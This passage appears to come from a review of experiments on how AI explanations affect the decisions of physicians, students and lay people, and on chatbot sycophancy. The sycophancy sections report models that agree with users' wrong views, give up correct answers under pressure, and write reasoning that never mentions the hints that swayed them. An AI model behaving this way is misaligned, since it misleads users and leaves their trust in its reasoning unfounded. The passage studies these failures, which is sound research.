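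Another difficulty with the firewall explanation is that someone who can identify only one skin disease in nine from a photograph has little knowledge to check an AI's reasons against. The physicians may instead have been cautious about all advice. They put the AI's right answer first in at most 42% of the cases where it was right, even if all their right first diagnoses came from those cases. But they included the right diagnosis somewhere in their three in about 60% of all cases. Many seem to have kept their own diagnosis at the top and added the AI's below it. That is sensible for a doctor who can order more tests, but it doesn't require being able to recognise a bad argument.

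One benefit of written reasons was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without any AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08), and this was still true when the AI was wrong.

The researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. They called participants "deferential" if they gave no right answers in the cases where the AI was wrong. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, and it was also higher among people who knew less about skin disease.

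This measure mixes deference with lack of skill. Without seeing any advice, a physician of average accuracy would get all two or three relevant cases wrong about three-quarters of the time, and a less skilled student would do so more often. The same problem affects the researchers' finding that deferential users are worse at the task to begin with. It is less serious for lay people, who were right 70% of the time unaided and so would rarely have missed both of their images by chance. Deferential lay people had an initial accuracy of 65.8%, against 72.5% for the rest.

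Half the participants saw the AI's advice before giving any answer of their own. They then answered again with the advice hidden, so everyone made two decisions about each image. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. However, seeing the advice first increased the share of deferential lay people by about 8 points, which could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that saw written reasons. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in physicians' resistance to wrong advice. That may be right, but each group had only about 19 physicians, so a 19-point increase represents three or four people.

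### Medical students choosing a drug

Khanna and colleagues tested their persuasiveness model on 257 medical students in China, in a task where more harm was possible. The students read about 15 patients. For each patient, they divided 100 percentage points among five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be the right choice, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and divided the points again. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had scored 61.7% in a preliminary test. The students' pay depended on their accuracy, as did a donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

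The researchers randomly assigned students to see advice with or without written reasons. The table gives the average percentage that students assigned to the right drug after seeing the advice:

| | Without reasons | With reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

Reasons improved the overall average by 3.3 points because the AI was right in most cases. As with the lay people, most of the harm came from the AI's wrong answer alone. When the AI recommended another drug without reasons, students gave the right drug only 14.3%.

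Seeing the AI's reasons did the most harm to students who had started with the right answer and then received wrong advice. They ended up assigning 35.7% to the right drug without reasons and 21.3% with them. When the AI agreed with students who had started with the right answer, reasons added less than a percentage point. Students who had started with a wrong answer and then received right advice gained nearly 14 percentage points from seeing the reasons.

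Reasons also made students more certain. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty as the sum of the squared shares that a student gave to the five drugs, so an even split scores 0.2 and full certainty scores 1. When the AI was wrong, the average score was 0.840 without reasons and 0.886 with them.

They also argue that reasons made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because reasons increased the size of students' revisions more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because students' initial answers agreed with right advice more often than with wrong advice, which left less room to revise towards the right advice.

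### Advice with probabilities

Showing how unsure the AI was did not stop its reasons from misleading students. Half of the students saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw the AI's two best options with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong, adding reasons lowered accuracy by 6.6 points for students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points for those who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a persuasive story makes an uncertain suggestion convincing.

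Probabilities did not leave students worse off overall when the AI erred:

| AI wrong: share given to the right drug | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two options with probabilities | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Students who saw probabilities did better than those who saw one recommendation, both with and without reasons. Their performance fell more when reasons were added because it started higher, and reasons removed most of the protection that probabilities had given. The difference between the two drops is uncertain, since each estimate has a standard error of more than two points.

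### Who gained and who lost

Khanna and colleagues then grouped students by their accuracy and confidence before seeing the advice. The last column weights the two effects by the AI's accuracy of 73%.

| Students before advice | Effect of reasons, AI right | Effect of reasons, AI wrong | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
| More accurate, unsure | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
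| Less accurate, confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less accurate, unsure | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

Confident students who were often wrong gained most, because reading the reasons could lead them to correct their mistakes. Accurate but unsure students lost most when the AI was wrong. In those cases, they gave the right drug 22.4% without reasons and 10% with them. Their average loss of 0.7 points is too small to distinguish from zero, so the evidence that reasons harm this group overall is weak, but there is stronger evidence that reasons harm them when the AI is wrong.

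This experiment and the one by Xu and colleagues measure different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict their warning that the least skilled users are the easiest to mislead. A weak student may follow wrong advice more readily and still lose little accuracy, because that student would probably have been wrong anyway.

### A simulated policy of selective explanation

If explanations help some people and harm others, an AI could give them selectively. Khanna and colleagues used their results to simulate two such policies. They estimate a gain of 4.4 points if the AI explains its advice only when its confidence is above 85%, and 4.7 points if it explains its advice only to the less accurate half of users, compared with 3.3 points if it always explains. They conclude that rules requiring explanations in all cases lose much of the possible benefit.

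These gains appear to cover only the decisions that come with reasons. The confidence rule applies to 52% of cases and the accuracy rule to 50% of users. Everyone else sees the bare answer and gains nothing from reasons, so the average over all decisions should be lower:

| Policy | Gain where reasons appear | Share with reasons | Gain over all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for everyone | 3.3 | 100% | 3.3 |
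| Only when the AI is confident | 4.4 | 52% | 2.3 |
| Only for less accurate users | 4.7 | 50% | 2.4 |

On this reading, explaining everything is the best of the three policies. The more accurate half of students also gained from reasons on average, so withholding reasons from them would lose that gain. Withholding reasons only from accurate but unsure students would be better in principle, but if they made up a quarter of users, the average would rise by less than 0.2 points.

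The confidence rule is also weak because the AI's confidence was almost useless for deciding when to explain. The AI was right in 74.4% of the cases where it was confident, barely more than its 73.4% overall. A selective policy needs a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, and an AI with a good signal could also use it to warn the user.

The paper's dollar values also look too small. It multiplies each gain by 500 million diagnoses a year and $11,000 per error, and values universal explanation at $1.82 billion. But a gain of 3.3 points would prevent 16.5 million errors, worth about $182 billion at that price. The mistake affects every policy equally, so it does not change their ranking.

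### Radiologists and chain-of-thought explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report the best result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years of experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans, typing the answer instead of choosing from a list. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments on each, or a chain-of-thought explanation that led to a single diagnosis.

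Radiologists given chain-of-thought explanations were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group, 7.2 points more than those given standard answers, and 9.7 points more than those given lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise and correct the AI's errors.

However, the formats also differed in how often they were right. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer. The chain-of-thought diagnoses were right in 80% of cases, the standard answers in 75%, and the first entry on the list in 65%. The gap between chain-of-thought and standard answers is only one case in 20, but that case could account for more than half of the 7.2-point advantage over standard answers. If radiologists accepted the right diagnosis in that case about 91% of the time and would otherwise all have missed it, it would add 4.6 points to their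 average.

The researchers checked this in two ways and got different results. When they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, the chain-of-thought group still had about 1.7 times the standard group's odds of a correct diagnosis. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. Accuracy in those cases was 94% with chain-of-thought explanations, 90% with standard answers and 96% with lists. These cases were easier (the control group got 78% of them right), so a real benefit might not have shown up. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and background, the advantage over standard answers was still about 7 points but no longer significant (p = 0.08).

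The data on wrong advice are a more direct test of whether radiologists caught errors:

| GPT-4's output | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five, first entry | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain-of-thought | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong. Radiologists rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses with chain-of-thought explanations and between 69% and 75% with standard answers, so step-by-step reasoning did not help them reject more errors. It seems to have helped by making them accept more right diagnoses. They accepted right diagnoses just as readily when the reasoning contained mistakes (94%) as when it did not (91%), which suggests they were not checking the steps closely.

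But the longer reasoning did not noticeably increase the radiologists' over-reliance either, whereas it did for the lay people and students. The comparison between formats is limited because GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each, so one group may have had easier errors to catch. The standard answers averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the chain-of-thought explanations, but they sometimes included a brief rationale, so the experiment was not a clean test of explanations against no explanations.

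Radiologists who were given a list did badly when its first entry was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete and discourage doctors from considering anything else. That can be only part of the reason, because in three of the seven cases where the first entry was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list, and radiologists who trusted the ranking would still have missed it.

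### How far specialists follow a bare figure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI gave no reasons for its estimates. The experts worked under time pressure on half of the images. The AI made their estimates more accurate overall, but they also gave up correct estimates for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical specialties had found rates of 6% to 11%. Some of the experts' reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart.

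The researchers also looked for anchoring, a tendency to stay too close to a number that one has seen. A common measure is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The weight given to advice is 0 if the pathologist ignores it and 1 if they adopt it completely. If a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI estimates 50% and the pathologist settles on 40%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. This weight can't be calculated when the AI and the pathologist give the same estimate, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each of the two numbers contributed to the final one. The AI's estimate contributed nearly as much as the pathologist's own.

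Averaging two independent estimates is sensible when they are about equally reliable, so experts who give their own estimate and the AI's about equal weight are not necessarily biased. In other studies, people have usually moved only about 30% of the way towards advice. The effect of time pressure is more worrying. Experts in a hurry relied more on the AI's number. They did not abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did abandon one, their errors were larger.

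More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, possibly because agreeing with it made them feel surer.

### What expertise protects against

The experiments' results conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Xu and colleagues and Khanna and colleagues both included a condition where the AI gave a prediction without reasons, which isolates the effect of the reasons. Spitzer and colleagues compared longer and shorter outputs whose diagnoses also differed. The answer formats differed too, and this affects how many of the mistakes caused by the AI appear in the accuracy figures. All of them appear when participants choose between two options, but many don't when participants give open answers on a task that most of them fail.

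Professional status is also a poor guide to expertise in a given task. The primary care physicians could rarely name a skin disease from a photograph, while the radiologists were working in their own field. The radiology results are the better evidence that expertise helps, because the researchers counted how often the radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses, and longer reasons barely changed that number. This fits the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that highlighted words helped people reject wrong predictions mainly when they probably already knew the answer.

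*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* also reports a benefit for specialists. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with AI support alone to 82.7% when the AI also gave explanations. This measure gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An average gain of this size could come from accepting correct advice more often, so it is not evidence that the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors.

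People who know the right answer may still be swayed by wrong advice if they doubt themselves. Among the more accurate students in Khanna and colleagues' study, adding reasons to wrong advice lowered accuracy about twice as much for unsure students as for confident ones, although these estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference. Similarly, the pathologists who were more confident in their own estimates relied less on the AI. However, students who were confident but inaccurate still changed their minds readily when the AI's advice came with an explanation, which usually made their answers more accurate.

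### How accurate the AI has to be

As in the invented example of 100 cases, reasons help on average only if the AI is right often enough. Suppose reasons raise accuracy by *g* points when the AI is right and lower it by *h* points when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability μ, the average effect is:

μ·*g* − (1 − μ)·*h*

This is zero when μ = *h* ÷ (*g* + *h*). Above that level, the gains outweigh the losses. For the students in Khanna and colleagues' study, *g* is 6.3 and *h* is 4.9, so the break-even accuracy is 4.9 ÷ 11.2, or about 44%. For the lay participants in Xu and colleagues' study, *g* is the 4.8 points that written reasons added to the bare prediction's gain, and *h* is the 6.5 points they added to its loss, so the break-even accuracy is 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%.

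| Group and comparison | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lay people, written reasons against prediction only | 58% |
| All medical students, reasons against none | 44% |
| Students shown a single recommendation | 32% |
| Students shown probabilities | 52% |
| More accurate, unsure students | 78% |
| Less accurate, confident students | 20% |

The AI was 83% accurate in the experiment with lay people and 73% accurate in the one with students, which was above the overall break-even point in both cases. Students who were accurate but unsure were the only subgroup whose break-even point was higher than the AI's accuracy. The break-even points are as uncertain as the effects they were calculated from, and those for subgroups are especially rough.

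All three experiments used OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation, which newer models have since overtaken. If the effects stayed the same and the AI were right 90% of the time, reasons would raise accuracy by 5.2 points for the students and 3.7 points for the lay people. Khanna and colleagues warn that better models will also write more persuasive reasons for their wrong answers, which would increase the harm in each wrong case. But when the AI was wrong and gave no reasons, the students chose the right drug only 14.3% of the time, so reasons could lower their accuracy in those cases by at most 14.3 points. Even then, if reasons still raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, they would help the students overall as long as the AI was right more than about 69% of the time.

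These effects will probably change as AI becomes more reliable, though. People will probably accept more of its answers without explanations, so adding explanations will make less difference, for better or worse. The remaining errors may be subtler, and a user who meets an error once in fifty cases has less reason to look for one. No experiment described here tested users with an AI that accurate.

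In all three experiments, people with AI help did worse than the AI did alone. The lay people reached 76% when the AI scored 83%, the students averaged about 71% when shown the AI's reasons, while it scored 73%, and Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 outperformed every group of radiologists. Zewe reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the dermatology researchers, attributed the lay people's improvement to greater reliance on a very good model. But if doctors are there to catch the AI's mistakes, the share of wrong advice they accept matters more than their average score.

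The break-even calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. The lay people's gains came mostly from recognising harmless moles, which spares them worry and an unnecessary appointment. But someone who believes a wrong "harmless" verdict may leave a melanoma untreated. If the errors that reasons cause were five times as serious as the errors they prevent, the break-even accuracy for lay people would rise from 58% to 87%, above the accuracy of the AI they used.

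## Experiments on AI that gives users reasons for what they already believe

In the medical experiments, the AI chose its answer without knowing what the user thought. Chatbot users often reveal their view in the question. Someone who asks whether new glasses could be causing their headaches has already named a suspect, and the chatbot may build its answer around it. This can start a loop:

1. The user reveals a view, here that the glasses are to blame.
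2. The model leans towards that view.
3. The model writes reasons for it, such as that new lenses can strain the eyes, and gives less space to other causes.
4. The user becomes more confident and rates the answer highly.
5. The developer trains the next model on such ratings, which teaches it to agree more.

Researchers have tested most of these links, but usually one or two at a time. There is good evidence that models tend to favour the user's view and that one-sided answers can make users more confident. It is less clear how much users' ratings make later models more sycophantic.

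### How often models side with the user

Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues then tested five AI assistants the same year. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the researchers looked for answers that matched users' views, deferred to users' factual claims or copied users' mistakes.

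Newer models still do this. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on questions with two possible answers, where a model that ignored the user's opinion would match it about half of the time. With no special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini matched it in 72% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of questions. They also gave the model three other sets of instructions and compared its accuracy on neutral questions with its accuracy after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer:

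| Instructions to the model | Neutral questions | After pressure from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Be mildly agreeable | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Be strongly agreeable | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The columns use different questions, so figures can be compared only within a column. The instructions had little effect on the model's knowledge but a large effect on whether it kept a correct answer.

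Models also side with users in personal disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave eleven models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writer the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because it is close to the average of the results for the paper's three sets of messages (48, 51 and 47).

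Some widely quoted figures overstate the problem. In a test called SycEval, models changed their answers under pressure in 58% of cases. But as Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, this includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The models went from right to wrong in only 14.7% of cases. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes another test, in which asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers on average. That question doesn't reveal what the user believes, so some of those changes may reflect uncertainty more than a tendency to agree with the user.

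### Why models lean towards the user

The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on human approval. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, and a model trained on such choices can learn to agree with users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

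Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, list other possible causes of sycophancy. A model may treat a user's guess as a request to find support for it, or may continue the conversation in line with what the user has said. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which measures sycophancy at different stages of training, disputes the emphasis on people's preferences.

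Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear increase in sycophancy over time. An increase would be expected if ratings made each generation of models more sycophantic than the last. Ratings may still make models more likely to agree with users, while developers' other training offsets this.

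### Reasons that leave out the user's influence

When a chatbot gives a sycophantic answer, its written reasoning often doesn't show that it was swayed, so the user may not know to discount the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added hints to reasoning questions, such as a user's suggestion of a particular answer. On thirteen kinds of task, the hints lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote step-by-step arguments for the suggested answers and almost never mentioned the hints.

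Later models that reason at length before answering have the same fault. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the researchers first record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. They then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is another option, which they pick at random. If the model switches to that option, a second language model checks whether the first model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

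Researchers disagree about what counts as acknowledging the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) requires the reasoning to depend on the hint, so a passing mention is not enough. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues instead that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers two ways this might happen. A hint could lead a model into an argument it would otherwise have recognised as flawed, or it could bias many small steps without making any of them absurd.

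The second possibility is worse for the user, because everything the chatbot says about lenses and eye strain may be true and nothing shows that it started from the user's guess. The user is therefore likely to treat the answer as an independent opinion.

### Confidence without new evidence

Batista and Griffiths show that this mistake is enough to mislead a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone is trying to find a hidden rule. They have seen some evidence, *d*₀, and the chatbot then shows them a new example, *d*₁. By Bayes' rule, the probability they should give to any possible rule *h* is:

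*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) · *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A rule's new probability depends on its old one and on how likely the example would be if the rule were true. This works if the example comes from the real world. A sycophantic chatbot instead picks an example that would be typical if the user's guess were right, and the user, unaware of this, counts it as evidence for the guess.

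Suppose everyone in a group thinks rule A is 60% likely and rule B is 40% likely, and when asked to guess the rule, 60% say A and 40% say B. One kind of example turns up two times in three under A and one time in three under B, and the reverse is true of the other kind. A chatbot gives each person an example drawn as if their guess were correct. On average, those who guessed A go from 60% to 64% sure of A, and those who guessed B go from 40% to 46% sure of B. Both camps become more confident in their guesses, but the group's average belief in A is still exactly 60%, because nobody has learned anything about the real rule.

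An article from United Nations University describes a related model in which each round of agreement also leads the user to propose a bolder version of the idea, which the AI then supports.

Batista and Griffiths tested their account with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. The AI showed two more sequences, and after each one, participants gave their guess again and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100.

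| How the AI chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Its own choice, with instructions to praise the user | 11.8% | not given here |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Its own choice, with no such instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1's default behaviour had much the same effect as an AI told to confirm people's guesses. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the true rule, and feel surer without having tested anything. Telling the AI to praise people did not make them less likely to find the rule than its default behaviour did, so the harm seems to have come from its choice of examples rather than from compliments.

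About 16% of the people who saw random sequences left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. This difference is unlikely to explain the result. Even if everyone who left had failed to find the rule, about 25% of the group would have found it, more than four times the share among people who used the unmodified AI. A bigger limitation is that the puzzle meant little to participants and the AI was their only source of evidence, whereas people who ask an AI about their headaches can also see a doctor or try taking off their glasses.

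### Conversations with agreeable chatbots

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after sycophantic replies than after disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7:

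| Rating | First imagined conflict | Second imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Willingness to ask it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who read sycophantic replies became more convinced and liked the answer better, which matches the fourth step of the loop. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

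However, the experiments had no neutral group because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people doubt themselves rather than approval making them surer. In the experiment on real conflicts, nobody knows who was in the right, so more confident participants were not necessarily more mistaken.

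The second experiment also bears on authority bias, because Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much. Krügel and colleagues likewise found that labels changed opinions of the adviser but not the effect of the advice. However, sycophancy had more effect on participants who considered the adviser objective, whichever label they saw. This is only a correlation, and people may call an adviser objective because it has convinced them.

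The effects may extend beyond a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. They conclude that sycophantic AI changes how users approach their closest relationships.

Political views seem harder to move. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 Americans discussed subjects such as gun control and abortion with chatbots. In the first experiment, according to Iyer, a chatbot that validated people's views made those views 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4 points. One that challenged them made their views 2.3 points less extreme. The comparison group had talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs, so the effects of agreement and disagreement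 can be separated, and they were about equally strong.

GPT-4o without instructions to agree or disagree did not make people's views significantly more extreme, in contrast to the effect of the unmodified GPT-5.1 in the number puzzle. Both the models and the tasks differ. People have encountered arguments about gun control for years before they discuss it with an AI, while in the puzzle they had only the examples that the AI gave them.

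### Separating agreement from reasons

In most of these conversations, the chatbot both agreed and gave reasons, so either the agreement or the reasons could have raised users' confidence. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to ask questions with known answers, collect each person's first answer, and then randomly assign each person an AI that agrees or disagrees, with or without an explanation. If reasons cause sycophantic reinforcement, people whose first answer was wrong should gain more confidence from an AI that agrees and gives reasons than from one that only agrees.

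None of the experiments described here does all of this, but Rathje and colleagues' third experiment comes closest. Hedrih (2026) describes its design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. The 1,183 participants talked about politics with GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the chatbots agreed with them and others disagreed. In both groups, some chatbots supplied facts and others only expressed their agreement or disagreement.

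People who heard agreement from the chatbots ended up with more extreme views than people who heard disagreement, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Agreement without facts did make the conversation more enjoyable. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts made people more extreme and certain, and that validation made them enjoy the chat.

This is the most direct evidence that reasons matter more than agreement. But each group had perhaps 240 people, and effects in the earlier experiment were two or three points, so a small effect of agreement alone could easily go unnoticed. Facts are also only one part of a logical explanation. Because political questions like these have no agreed answer, the experiment can show that people became more certain but not that they accepted more errors.

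*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) also tested the effects of information and flattery separately. Participants read AI search results that argued for or against ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The direction of the information had a strong effect on participants' opinions, and the tone had a smaller, separate effect. The researchers assigned the direction regardless of participants' existing views, so this is evidence about persuasion in general more than about reinforcement. Biased information had more influence on people who tend to assume that machines are accurate and objective, as the authority account predicts, but less influence on people who already trusted AI, which the account does not predict.

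*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) has a similar structure, but it tests how people respond when an AI's own sources disagree rather than when the AI disagrees with the person. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with or without explanations, and the AI's reading of the photographs sometimes conflicted with its reading of the car's details.

### Explanations and confirmation bias

An AI that never adapts to its user can still reinforce a belief if the user pays more attention to the parts of an explanation that support that belief. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already thinks.

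The interviews in *EUCA* (2021) suggest that why people want explanations depends on whether the AI agrees with them. When it agreed, several participants were less interested in checking its reasons, and one said they might "not even waste my time". Others wanted the reasons as a "confidence boost". For example, a participant pricing a house wanted a list of points to use against anyone who said the price was too high, which would help defend the price rather than test it.

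Agreement alone can also make people more certain. *What's the Difference?* describes an experiment in which AI advice raised people's certainty more when it matched their first judgement. This increase is reasonable only if the AI did not take its opinion from the user.

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) examines how explanations change what people believe about a task. Participants made decisions alone, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and an explanation of which features had counted most. Lay people played an investment game, and property professionals estimated asking prices for real German apartments. An earlier version of the paper reports that participants shifted their attention towards the features that the explanations emphasised. They also revised their beliefs about which features mattered, but unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation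 bias. For example, if a property expert overrates balconies, an explanation that emphasises balconies may strengthen that belief more than one that ignores them weakens it. The expert would then repeat the mistake in later valuations, including those made without the AI.

Despite confirmation bias, people can still be persuaded by reasons against their own view. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. Among people with no experience of AI who saw written explanations, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% switched when it was wrong. The explanations barely helped them decide when to switch. Sycophancy adds to this problem because a sycophantic AI is more likely to repeat the user's own errors, which the user is least likely to question.

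### When people discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann report the strongest evidence against the loop. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or did not, and then decided. If the AI reinforced what people already thought, chatting should have pushed people with opposite leanings further apart.

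The AI was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. But chatting with it brought people's decisions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the opposite. On tasks with right answers, the chat also made people slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even a biased set of arguments usually includes something the user had not considered.

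Instructing the AI to be more sycophantic doubled the gap between supporting and opposing arguments to 59 points and shrank the moderating effect. Decisions still ended up no further apart than those of people who had not chatted (p = 0.34). So sycophancy pushed people towards their first leaning, as in the experiments on conflicts and politics, but the useful content of the advice offset this. The result may depend on the decision. Participants were new to these problems and could easily have missed a relevant point, whereas someone angry with a friend may have more invested in being right.

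People found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues found the reverse, but they compared sycophantic replies with disapproving ones rather than with an ordinary chatbot's.

Naveed and Fain compared an ordinary model with one instructed to put accuracy first and with two sycophantic versions, in an experiment where 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the ordinary model 4.26 for trust and 4.41 for satisfaction on average, and the accuracy-first model 3.73 and 3.76. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the ordinary one. Approval seems to level off at about the amount of agreement that chatbots already offer, so user ratings give developers a reason to keep that amount but not to add more.

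It is unclear what people disliked about the accuracy-first model. Its instructions affected both its opinions and its warmth, and people may object to a cold tone more than to disagreement. In a study by Sun and Wang, cited by Conlon and Schwardmann, agreement raised trust when it came without flattery, which suggests that people respond to agreement and flattery separately.

Obvious praise may make people suspicious when a one-sided selection of facts would not. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study considered chatbots that agreed with them unbiased and chatbots that disagreed highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side.

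## A field experiment and records of everyday use

Most of the experiments described so far used tasks that researchers had set up. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, instead used the routine work of MIT Solve, an organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs competitions for projects tackling social problems. Like many online experiments, it compared people who had no AI advice with people who saw a recommendation alone or one with written reasons.

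### Screening applications at MIT Solve

MIT Solve receives thousands of applications a year. Its staff reject roughly half of them in a first screening, and outside judges choose finalists from the rest. Screeners ask five questions about each application:

1. Is it complete, appropriate and intelligible?
2. Does the project have at least a prototype?
3. Does it address the challenge?
4. Does it depend on technology?
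5. Is it good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time?

Solve's staff consider the questions about the prototype, the challenge and the technology objective. They consider completeness and quality matters of opinion.

The researchers randomly chose 48 of the 531 applications to a 2024 competition on access to healthcare. For each question, they showed OpenAI's GPT-4 one application that had passed and one that had failed the year before, then asked it to reason step by step about the new application and estimate the probability that the application met the criterion. They counted any estimate below 75% as a fail. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 applications.

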